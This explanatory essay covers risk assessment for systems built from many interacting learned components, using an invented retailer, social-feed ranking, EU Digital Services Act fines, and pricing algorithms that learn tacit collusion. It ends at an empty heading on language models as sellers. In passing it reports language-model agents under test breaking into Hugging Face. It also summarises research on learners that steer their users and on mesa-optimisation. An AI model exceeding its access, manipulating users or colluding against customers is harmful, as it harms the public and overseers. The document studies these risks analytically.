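# Risks of large systems built from many interacting learned components, and how to assess them

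## What these systems are and what it means to assess their risk

Many large software systems now consist of parts that learn. On a video platform, one model chooses what each viewer sees and another sets the price of the advertisement beside it. Online sellers use pricing algorithms that respond to rivals' algorithms, and companies give language models tools and have several of them share a task. Such a system can cause harm even when each part passes its own tests. Harms from interactions between automated parts include the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, and the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by language-model agents that OpenAI was testing.

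Engineers fit the behaviour of a *learned component* to data or reward instead of writing it as rules. This changes what a test can establish. A tester can check an ordinary software module against its written specification. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training examples take the place of that specification for a learned component, and they are always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input.

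A component's *objective* is the quantity its developers train or instruct it to raise or lower, such as weekly revenue or forecast error. An *agent* is a learned component that observes, decides and acts over several steps with little human direction.

*Coupling* means any channel through which one component's output changes another's input, training data or reward. Engineers design some couplings. Others appear when a team starts using a model's output without telling the people who built the model. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists this problem as "undeclared consumers". A *feedback loop* is a chain of couplings that brings a component's output back to it as input or training data. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) warned that undeclared consumers can create hidden feedback loops between systems.

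A system is "large" here when it has many components, several teams or companies own them, and no one sees the whole. This has little to do with the size of any one model. A small firm that rents its software from four suppliers can have a large system.

### An invented retailer

One example is an online shop that sells household goods. The shop and all its figures are invented. A forecasting component predicts demand for each product, and its developers judge it by the gap between forecast and actual sales. A pricing component, rented from an outside supplier, sets prices to raise revenue and clear stock. An ordering component buys from manufacturers to avoid running out of stock at the lowest storage cost. Agents answer customers' questions and grant refunds, and three other agents check each draft reply before it goes out. All of these agents run on the same language model.

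Suppose the shop normally sells 1,000 kettles a week at €40. The pricing component cuts the price to €32 for two weeks and sales rise to 1,500 a week. Weekly revenue rises from €40,000 to €48,000, so the component has met its objective. The forecaster's inputs include recent sales but not the price. Its developers had tried adding the price, but this didn't improve the forecasts because prices hardly moved in their historical data. The forecaster therefore projects sales of 1,500 a week, and the ordering component buys eight weeks' supply, or 12,000 kettles. The price then returns to €40, sales fall back to 1,000 a week, and after eight weeks 4,000 kettles remain in the warehouse. The pricing component responds to the surplus by cutting the price again, which raises sales and therefore the next forecast.

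The forecast was wrong only because another component moved the price back. More training on the old data would not have helped, but passing the planned price to the forecaster would repair the coupling between the two components.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes a similar real case, in which a real-estate company's automated system bought over 6,000 houses after its neural network had misjudged house prices during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company lost more than 420 million US dollars. A competitor that kept people supervising its purchases was relatively unharmed. In that case the price forecasts were visibly wrong, and the buying system acted on them. The kettle failure is harder to detect because every component's own measurements look good until the unsold stock piles up.

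### Why testing the components one by one is not enough

Engineers have long handled complexity by taking a system apart, studying the pieces and adding up the results. This often works. The weight of a machine, for example, is the sum of the weights of its parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, lists the conditions this approach requires. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do in the whole. They must not be subject to feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and an analyst must be able to examine their interactions two at a time. The retailer's system meets none of these conditions. The forecaster's input depends on the pricing component, the forecaster's developers tested it on data from a period of stable prices, it is part of a feedback loop, and the surplus appears only when pricing, forecasting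 and ordering act together.

The handbook's examples involve no machine learning. In one, a car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them and no one could drive them ashore. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked as intended. Thomas calls such events "component interaction accidents" in an MIT thesis. The broader term *system-level failure* covers any harmful outcome of the whole system that can occur even when every component does what its developers tested it to do.

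*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result alone may reach it together when the result requires a combination of capabilities. At a retailer, for example, one agent might be able to look up a customer's address and another to redirect a parcel, while stealing a parcel requires both capabilities. The paper's counterexample is deliberately minimal, with only three capabilities. It shows that checking each agent separately does not guarantee that the whole system is safe, but it does not show how often real systems fail this way.

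Experiments give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the preprint *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four language-model agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, judge 5,760 synthetic credit applications in sequence. They tested all 24 possible orders with the same model and instructions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on order alone. Elsewhere the preprint gives the spread for small models as 59 percentage points, so the exact figure is unreliable, though both reported spreads are large.

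When the four agents instead voted independently and a judge model combined their votes, order no longer mattered, but the small-model system approved about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit. A 70-billion-parameter model in the same arrangement still distinguished between applicants, approving 75% of the weakest and 90% of the strongest. This result does not fit well with the paper's thesis that safety depends on how agents are connected and not on the scale of the model. Both seem to matter, at least for the 2024 open models in the experiment.

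In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and concluded that established software tests remain necessary but cover only part of what an assessor has to show. They focus on failures that arise from interactions among the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents, so the evidence has to cover whole sequences of actions. Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether a system stays valid over time. This gap matters for feedback loops, which may take weeks to do damage. The counts measure the amount of published research, not its quality.

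There is also a practical objection to demanding proof about the whole system. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety-relevant learned components, holds that complete statistical evidence for an entire system is typically neither available nor required in industry. Engineers combine measurements of selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and they can use guarantees about one component to support the assumptions behind the next. This approach is reasonable and would help the retailer. If the forecaster came with the written condition "accurate while prices stay within their past range", someone connecting it to a pricing component would have a reason to stop. But the method depends on a person comparing guarantees with assumptions across team boundaries, and no one has that job when each team sees only part of the system.

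Interaction does harm in four main ways:

- In a feedback loop, a component's output returns to it and strengthens an error or tendency, as with the kettles.
- A *cascade* is a failure that spreads from component to component, each one triggering the next, as when a wrong stock count leads to a wrong order and then to a wrong promise to a customer.
- *Correlated failure* means that several components fail together because they share a model, data or an environment, so that a false statement that gets past one of the retailer's three checking agents will probably get past the other two.
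- In mutual adaptation, components keep adjusting to one another until they settle into a pattern that no one chose, such as high prices across a market.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe a different risk that is easy to confuse with this one. Training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which they call *mesa-optimisation*, and that goal may differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red may head for red objects instead in a maze with blue doors. This mismatch lies within a single trained model, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that a "mesa-optimizer" is not a subsystem or subagent. The harms considered here arise between components. The retailer's warehouse can fill up even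 if its forecaster does no search and has no goal of its own, and the retailer would still overbuy if every model had exactly the goal its developers intended.

### Failure modes, hazards and risks

Khlaaf (2023) complains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that writers on AI often use these words interchangeably. A *failure mode* is a specific way in which a system can fail, regardless of how likely or serious the failure is. One example is the forecaster projecting promotional sales as ordinary demand. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to harm under some conditions of its environment. Thomas (2013) defines it slightly more strictly, as a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The 4,000 surplus kettles are a hazard because they cost the shop little if a cold winter brings buyers, but a lot if the manufacturer releases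 a new model and refuses returns.

*Risk* is a possible harm together with its probability and severity. If the kettles cost €25 each and the shop puts the yearly chance of writing them off at one in five, the risk is a one-in-five chance of losing €100,000. In Khlaaf's own example, the hazard is language model output that is biased against some groups. She describes its risk by a severity, "critical", and a likelihood, between one in a thousand and one in ten.

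Keeping the terms apart helps prevent readers from mistaking a list of the ways each component can fail for a list of hazards. The warehouse can fill up even if none of the listed failures happens. Khlaaf makes this objection to applying Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, a part-by-part method from hardware engineering, to AI. The method is used to find defects in components, and it was made for parts that wear out at random and at measurable rates, whereas software fails because of its design.

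Tan and colleagues offer a wider list to start from. In their taxonomy, *first-order risks* come from choices made in conceiving, designing and building a machine-learning system, and *second-order risks* follow when the resulting failures affect the real world. There are nine first-order risks; the examples in the table are invented.

| First-order risk | Where it comes from | Example at the retailer |
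|---|---|---|
| Application | The intended use itself | Agents decide on refunds, so errors cost customers money |
| Misapplication | A use the makers did not intend | A manager plans a ten-year lease with a weekly forecaster |
| Algorithm | An unsuitable model or training method | No one can explain the forecaster's errors |
| Training and validation data | Faulty or unrepresentative data | Sales records from a time of stable prices |
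| Robustness | Noisy or unfamiliar inputs | Customers write in dialect |
| Design | The way developers framed the task | Sales stand in for demand, though an empty shelf sells nothing |
| Implementation | Bugs in code or in outside libraries | An update shifts all dates by a day |
| Control | Difficulty of stopping the system | Orders reach manufacturers before anyone reviews them |
| Emergent behaviour | Learning after deployment, or systems interacting | The kettle loop |

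The second-order risks are safety, discrimination, security, privacy, environmental and organisational risk, and other ethical risks such as psychological manipulation. Tan and colleagues argue that the division saves work because an assessor who rules out a first-order risk can also drop the second-order risks that would follow from it. This is sound only if the first-order list is complete for the system being assessed, and the list includes interaction only as part of one of its nine entries. The other part of that entry, learning after deployment, covers models that update themselves as data arrive, but models that engineers continuously retrain are classed in a footnote as trained on static data. A retailer that retrained its forecaster every night could therefore skip the entry, even though nightly retraining is enough to create a feedback loop.

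### Identification, analysis and evaluation

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a guideline known as ISO 31000, divides risk assessment into three steps and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are an organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. The narrower sense given above, harm with a probability and a severity, suits safety work better. ISO is preparing a third edition and closed comments on the committee draft in March 2026.

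*Risk identification* means finding and describing what could happen. For the retailer, this requires a diagram of the couplings, because any risk missed at this stage will not be estimated later.

*Risk analysis* works out how likely each listed harm is and how bad it would be. Arithmetic can hide interaction at this stage. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for estimating AI risk continuously, begins from

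$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)},$$

where $R$ is the risk of the system and the three terms are the shares allocated to its datasets, hardware and models. The paper is candid that this is a first approximation, that the terms are not independent and that they absorb any interaction between components; users can add separate interaction terms. Without such a term, the kettle loop would raise the number for data or for models and send engineers to inspect parts that work.

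*Risk evaluation* compares the results with criteria that the organisation has set. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *ISO 31000:2018* describes this step as applying those criteria to determine a risk's scale, significance and priority. If the retailer accepts at most a one-in-ten yearly chance of a write-off above €50,000, the risk from the kettles exceeds that limit and someone has to act.

In machine learning, "evaluation" usually means measuring how well a model performs, often on data held back from training. Such a score can inform risk analysis, but it includes no judgement about what is acceptable. Tan and colleagues point out that relying on it also means assuming that the world in which the model will work resembles its training data. Coupling between components undermines that assumption, because one component's actions change the data that another receives.

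Before any of the three steps, an assessor has to choose the *unit of assessment*: a component, a model, a product, an organisation's system or a market. Assessors have traditionally focused on the organisation's own interests. Tan and colleagues went through two established lists of software risks and found that only one risk in twelve on the first, and two in sixty-four on the second, concerned harm to users or the outside world. The retailer's criterion has the same bias, because it counts the shop's write-offs but not the harm to a manufacturer who hires staff to fill inflated orders and dismisses them eight weeks later. If many shops rent the same forecaster and pricing component, that manufacturer may receive inflated orders from all of them at once. This would be a *systemic risk*, a risk of harm to a whole market, sector or society beyond the users of one product, though laws define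 the term more narrowly. Even a thorough assessment of a single shop would miss it.

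## Recommendation and advertising systems on large platforms

The invented retailer's problem came from a feedback loop between two learned components, a forecaster and a pricing component. A feed on a large social platform passes every post through many more learned components, most of which learn from records of how users reacted to earlier feeds. X (2026) has published code and documentation for its "For You" feed, so that feed's structure is unusually well known.

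When a user opens the app, X's system first selects candidate posts. It gathers recent posts from the accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model searches everyone else's. One half of this model turns the user's features and past reactions into a list of numbers, and the other half turns each post into another list. The search multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Simple rules then remove duplicates, old posts and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

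A ranking model estimates how the user would react to each remaining post. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. It produces probabilities for fifteen reactions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system combines them into one score,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{reaction}_i),$$

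where $P(\text{reaction}_i)$ is the estimated probability that this user reacts in way $i$, and $w_i$ is a fixed weight, positive for a like and negative for a report.

The company decides what the feed is for by setting the weights. In 2023, Twitter (now X) gave a like half the weight of a retweet and a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. X's 2026 documentation gives no numbers. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, puts the weights at 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. That reading may be wrong, so these figures are only illustrative.

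In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A second post has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.047, or about 0.17, and ranks higher. If the company lowers the reply weight from 5 to 1, the scores become 0.06 and about 0.01, and the order reverses. The models are unchanged, so no test of the ranking model's accuracy would detect the difference.

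After scoring, the system marks down repeated posts by the same author and selects the top of the list. A last filter removes spam and violent content. X also runs classifiers that label posts for spam, topic and breaches of its rules. A separate module inserts advertisements and keeps them away from sensitive posts. According to JOPR, that module can reorder ordinary posts after ranking so that each advertisement appears next to suitable posts.

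Platforms choose advertisements by auction. According to an Instagram help page, models calculate a total value for each competing advertisement from the advertiser's bid, the estimated rate at which users will act and a quality score, and the highest total wins. The action is whatever result the advertiser has asked for, according to Meta's *Bidding overview*. Leaving quality aside, if a furniture shop bids €10 for a sale that has a 1% chance, its bid is worth €0.10 per display. A games company that bids €4 for a sale with an estimated 3% chance wins, because its bid appears to be worth €0.12. If the true chance is 2.4%, the games company's bid was worth less than €0.10, and the furniture shop should have won.

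The platform trains the retrieval, ranking and advertising models, mostly on its users' recorded behaviour. Moderation classifiers usually learn from examples labelled by human reviewers. Advertisers choose bids, audiences and goals, and some use bidding software that also learns. X's documentation does not state which teams maintain which models. However responsibility is divided, the models can affect one another. For example, a classifier's label can move a post down the page to suit an advertisement. The post then gets fewer clicks, and the ranking model later trains on that click data.

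### Entanglement and feedback loops

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes the faults that such systems develop. It uses *entanglement* for the way a model mixes its inputs, and summarizes the result as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, the model may start to use all its other inputs differently. Adding or dropping an input, or changing a training setting or a threshold, has the same effect.

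Entanglement also makes improvements risky. Suppose the advertising model has overestimated sales by a quarter for a year, as it did for the games company. A second model that takes those estimates as input will have learned to lower them. If the team responsible for the first model corrects the error without notice, the second model will keep lowering estimates that are now right. Sculley and colleagues describe the same danger in systems that average several models. Averaging helps because the models make different errors, so improving one model can make the system less accurate if that model's remaining errors resemble those of the others.

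Undeclared consumers, which use a model's output without telling the team that maintains it, spread the problem further. Sculley and colleagues write that engineers near a deadline will use the most convenient signal unless access controls stop them. On a social platform, the team that sends notifications might find the ranking model's reply estimates in a log and use them to decide whom to alert. Every later change to the ranking model would then change who opens the app, which would change the data the ranking model trains on.

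Sculley and colleagues call a feedback loop *direct* when a model influences the selection of its own future training data, and *hidden* when two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page and another the reviews beside them. When either improves, users click differently on both. Hidden loops can also form between different companies' systems. If two investment firms' stock-prediction models are linked this way through the market, a bug in one changes the other's trades. Both kinds of loop are harder to notice when they act slowly, for instance because engineers seldom update the models.

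A simple example shows how a direct loop can do damage. Suppose articles A and B are equally good, and readers click on the first position 12% of the time and the second 4% of the time, regardless of which article is there. By chance, A comes first for 10,000 visits, so it collects 1,200 clicks and B collects 400. A ranker trained on raw clicks rates A three times as high as B and keeps it on top, and the next day's log shows the same ratio.

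Testing on held-back data would not expose the error, because the ranker predicts 12% for A and 4% for B, and the held-back clicks match those rates. Adding position as an input would not help either, because A came first on every visit, so the log cannot separate the effect of the article from the effect of its position. But if the site shuffles the order on 1,000 visits, both articles get about 80 clicks, 60 from the roughly 500 visits where they come first and 20 from the visits where they come second. Sculley and colleagues recommend some randomisation of this kind, or keeping part of the data free from the model's influence. They regard bandit algorithms, which try out uncertain options, as the theoretically correct solution, but doubt that these scale to the number of choices real systems face.

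Their evidence is engineering experience, and they do not measure how common each fault is. X's current design removes some of the causes. The company has dropped its hand-built inputs, so fewer signals can change without notice, and its ranking model scores each post independently of the other posts under consideration. But readers still see posts in an order and next to one another, and the model now depends almost entirely on a history of reactions that earlier rankings helped produce.

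A platform's published ranking formula isn't enough to determine its effects. When Twitter released the 2023 version of its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the score boost for paying subscribers might less than double their reach or more than quadruple it. The result depends on a feedback loop between users and ranking, which only the company could measure.

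### Learners that change their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers recommenders that change their users, unlike the ranker in the example of the two articles, which only misjudged its readers. A system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, but it can also improve if its users become easier to predict, for instance because people with unusual tastes leave. The paper uses *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a learner's input data that the learner itself causes. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a good collision alarm prevents collisions it predicted.

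Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that training can act on. A recommender that drives away unpredictable users may make more accurate predictions next month. A learner that receives credit only for the present click cannot learn this, so the incentive stays *hidden*. They warn that changing the training method can reveal the incentive to the learner, even if the developers keep the same objective.

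One of their tests is a small one-player game in which a learner chooses at each step to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. Cooperating stands for influencing one's own future inputs, which the designers do not want, so a learner trained for immediate reward passes if it defects. Under ordinary training, learners almost always passed.

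Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that cooperates benefits one step later, so it scores better at selection and is more likely to be copied. Learners in large populations often failed the test. In a separate experiment with Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, three of five runs failed without this selection. The learner's previous and current actions were correlated, so it credited cooperation with rewards that came from the previous step.

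They also built a toy news recommender in which a user's interest in a topic grows whenever the top article covers it, and users return more often when they see topics they like. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the simulated audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. When compared at equal accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy.

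The proposed remedy was to rotate learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own influence. It worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they wrote the shift in users' interests into the simulation, so their results cannot establish that real readers change in this way. But the results weaken the common reassurance that a model trained only on the next click cannot learn to steer people. A company also selects for delayed effects when it runs several rankers for some months and keeps the one with the best user retention, whatever objective each ranker has.

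### What experiments on real feeds have found

In the best-known case of a platform changing its ranking weights, Facebook began in January 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly comments and shares, over passive reading. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that Facebook's own researchers had linked the change to angrier posts, because publishers and political parties had started to write whatever drew comments. The documents are good evidence of what employees believed, but they do not compare Facebook with an otherwise identical platform that kept the old weights.

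Randomised experiments make such comparisons, and for some years most found no detectable effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises this earlier research. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Studies of Google's search engine and of YouTube found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with.

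Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranking algorithm off is a poor way to test the effects it had while on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment measured the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

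Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed. Those moved to the ranked feed were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise policy issues that Republicans emphasise, and 5.2 points less likely to reduce their use of X. They scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. Turning ranking off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party allegiance, well-being or *affective polarisation*, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other.

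A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, liberal posts were 3% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People moved to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists. As a result, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of participants who had never switched.

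The ranking model influences whom a user follows, and the list of followed accounts supplies later candidates, which creates a feedback loop through the first step of the pipeline. Switching off the ranking model leaves that list in place. An assessor who removes a component and sees no improvement therefore cannot conclude that the component did no harm, because part of its effect may persist elsewhere in the system.

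People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, and Gauthier and colleagues concede that this could explain part of the contrast between switching ranking on and switching it off. The group in which ranking had an effect was also fairly small, about 1,200 people. The estimates describe the feed of 2023, and X has since released code for a ranking model based on Grok.

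In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change. For ten days they reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people without deleting anything, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up for some and down for others. Northeastern Global News reported that participants who saw fewer such posts near the top became two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became two points cooler. This effect is small, but Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on the same outcome. The two results are compatible because X's own ranking changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to matter for hostility between parties.

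All these experiments change the feeds of individuals while everyone else's stay the same, so they miss effects that reach the whole platform. If publishers across a platform write angrier posts because the weights reward comments, as the Facebook documents suggest, people in both arms of an experiment read those posts, and the measured difference between the arms is near zero.

### Yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

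In the European Union, large platforms must make the first assessment of harm across their own services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the *systemic risks* that stem from the design, functioning or use of their service. The law groups these risks into four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. Article 34 requires platforms to consider how their recommendation, advertising and moderation systems influence these risks. The assessment therefore covers a service with all its components, whereas the AI Act's code of practice covers general-purpose models.

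Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce the risks they have found. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, checks compliance each year. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and platforms must also give eligible researchers access to public data. The European Commission, which supervises the largest services, can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

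Platforms publish their assessments after the audit. For each risk, the reports typically rate its likelihood and severity, describe the countermeasures, and rate the risk that remains. This format suits separate risks better than risks that arise from interactions between components. The Commission's 2026 decisions are based largely on what companies left out of their assessments.

In July the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA penalty at the time. According to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), the company had assessed its moderation but had not properly assessed how its recommendation and advertising systems spread illegal goods, and the Commission's own tests found many illegal products that these systems had promoted before moderators removed them. AliExpress had also relied on a single numerical indicator,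 which did not measure whether illegal listings were appearing or coming back in altered form, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*.

A removal rate alone would be inadequate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose moderators delete 95 of 100 illegal listings within a week. If each listing gets 10 views in that week, customers see illegal offers 1,000 times. If the recommender favours new listings and each gets 500 views, customers see illegal offers 50,000 times. The removal rate is 95% in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how the recommender and the moderators interact.

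The European Commission fined the marketplace Temu €200 million in May. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reports that the Commission faulted Temu's risk assessment for underestimating risks and lacking solid evidence, including on its recommendation systems and its programme for paying influencers. A testing organisation had bought goods from the site for the Commission, and a very high share of the phone chargers failed basic electrical tests. Temu called the fine disproportionate and objected that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its present systems. Whether or not Temu is right about its present systems, delay is a problem for yearly reports on software that companies change all the time, because a verdict can come two years after the system it describes.

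The case against TikTok comes closest to the argument of Krueger and colleagues. In February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. According to Mondaq's *Major Platform Hit With DSA Breach*, the Commission alleged that TikTok's assessment paid too little attention to minors' use at night and to how often people opened the app. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* describes further preliminary findings on "rabbit holes". The Commission believes that the feed responds to a user's attention by supplying more of the same, including videos about depression or body image, and that TikTok has not adequately assessed this. TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that users have direct control over what they see. The preliminary findings are accusations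 that TikTok can still answer, and they do not establish how many users the loop harms.

Outsiders have trouble checking either side. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for restricting researchers' access to public data and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements. The fine also covered a "verified" badge that misled users. The Commission did not publish the decision, but a committee of the US House of Representatives did. Alaphilippe (2026) recounts in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission defended withholding it partly by arguing that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The concern is understandable, but withholding the decision also deprives other platforms and their auditors of a worked example of an assessment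 that failed.

AliExpress has until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its faults, but the plan will cover only its own marketplace. If AliExpress removes a seller's unsafe toys, the seller can list them the same day on Temu, where a different recommender, trained on data from other customers, starts to promote them.

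## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

AliExpress runs both its recommender and its moderation, so the Commission can order one company to assess the two together. When competing sellers each use a pricing algorithm, no company owns the whole system, but the algorithms still affect one another because each takes its rivals' latest prices as input. Such software is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research finding that over a third of the vendors of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015.

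Suppose two shops sell similar kettles. At the *competitive price*, neither shop could earn more by changing its price alone, and each makes a profit of €10,000 a week. A single owner of both shops would charge a higher *monopoly price* and make €16,000 a week per shop. Now suppose both shops charge slightly less than the monopoly price and make €15,000 a week each. A shop that undercuts the other could make €20,000 in the first week. But if the other shop then cuts its own price, and both make only €10,000 in each of the next two weeks before prices recover, the first shop makes €40,000 over three weeks instead of €45,000. Because undercutting would lose a shop €5,000, both keep their prices high, and customers go on paying the high price even though the shops never agreed on it.

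Economists call this *tacit collusion* and the retaliatory price cut a *punishment*. High prices alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that an algorithm may overcharge because it has failed to find a more profitable price, in which case its owner would probably soon replace it. An algorithm will stay in use if overcharging is its most profitable course. Competition authorities usually pursue explicit agreements, so tacit collusion mostly escapes them.

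### Q-learning in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would arrive at such a pattern by themselves. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation and each column for an action. Each cell holds an estimate of all the profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation, with later profit counting for less. After every action the program updates one cell:

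$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\bigl(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best value in the next row}\bigr)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight given to a new experience, and $\delta$ is the weight given to future profits. Suppose a cell holds 200, the program makes a profit of 12, and the best value in the row for the new situation is 210. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new experience is worth $12 + 0.95 \times 210 = 211.5$, and the cell rises to about 201.7.

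The simulated market had two firms, each with a product that cost 1 to make. Customers chose one of the two products or bought neither. In every period, the firms' pricing programs simultaneously chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price of about 1.47 to just above the monopoly price of roughly 1.9. Each program received both prices from the previous period and its own profit. It started with no information about demand, could not send messages and had no instruction to collude. Its table had 3,375 cells, one for each combination of the 225 (15 × 15) possible pairs of previous prices and the 15 prices it could choose next.

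A program has to try each cell many times, so at first it set prices at random, and then did so less and less often. The researchers ended a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. This took between about 400,000 periods and several million. They then measured how far profits had risen above the competitive level with a *profit-gain index*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{actual profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

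The index is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under perfect collusion. For the two kettle shops it is (15 − 10) / (16 − 10), or 0.83. In the experiment, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across all the learning rates and amounts of experimentation tested.

To find out what held prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period, then let both programs continue as they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the second program responded in the next period by cutting its price about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The first program then also charged a low price. Both prices climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and from a starting price of 1.78 it cost the undercutting firm 3 to 4% of its discounted profit on average.

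When the forced cut was small, both programs then cut their prices below the forced price before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment and is hard to explain as a system drifting back to its resting point after a push. The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment needs. Programs that could not remember past prices made only modest gains, and so did programs that gave little weight to the future. With $\delta$ at 0.35, the index fell to 0.16.

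Neither program was faulty, and customers were worse off because both did well. Each usually earned within half a percent of the most it could have earned against the other's strategy, so testing either program against its own objective would have given an excellent result.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Real sellers seldom disclose which pricing software they use, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer which German petrol stations had adopted it. Such software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers searched each station's record for abrupt changes in pricing of the kind software would cause, and most of the changes they found occurred around the time it was introduced. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, so comparing their margins directly could mislead. The researchers therefore used a brand's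 adoption at headquarters to predict adoption at its stations.

Assad and colleagues reported in their December 2020 draft that adopting pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, concluded in their own summary that the software may have softened competition.

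If the software had only predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should also have gained from it, as should a station whose one rival did not use it. The contrast between one adopter and two suggests that the effect came from interaction between the algorithms. A trial of the software at only one of two competing stations would therefore have found no problem. But the study has no data on the software's internal workings, so it does not establish that the algorithms punished price cuts as the Q-learning programs did.

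### Language models as sellers

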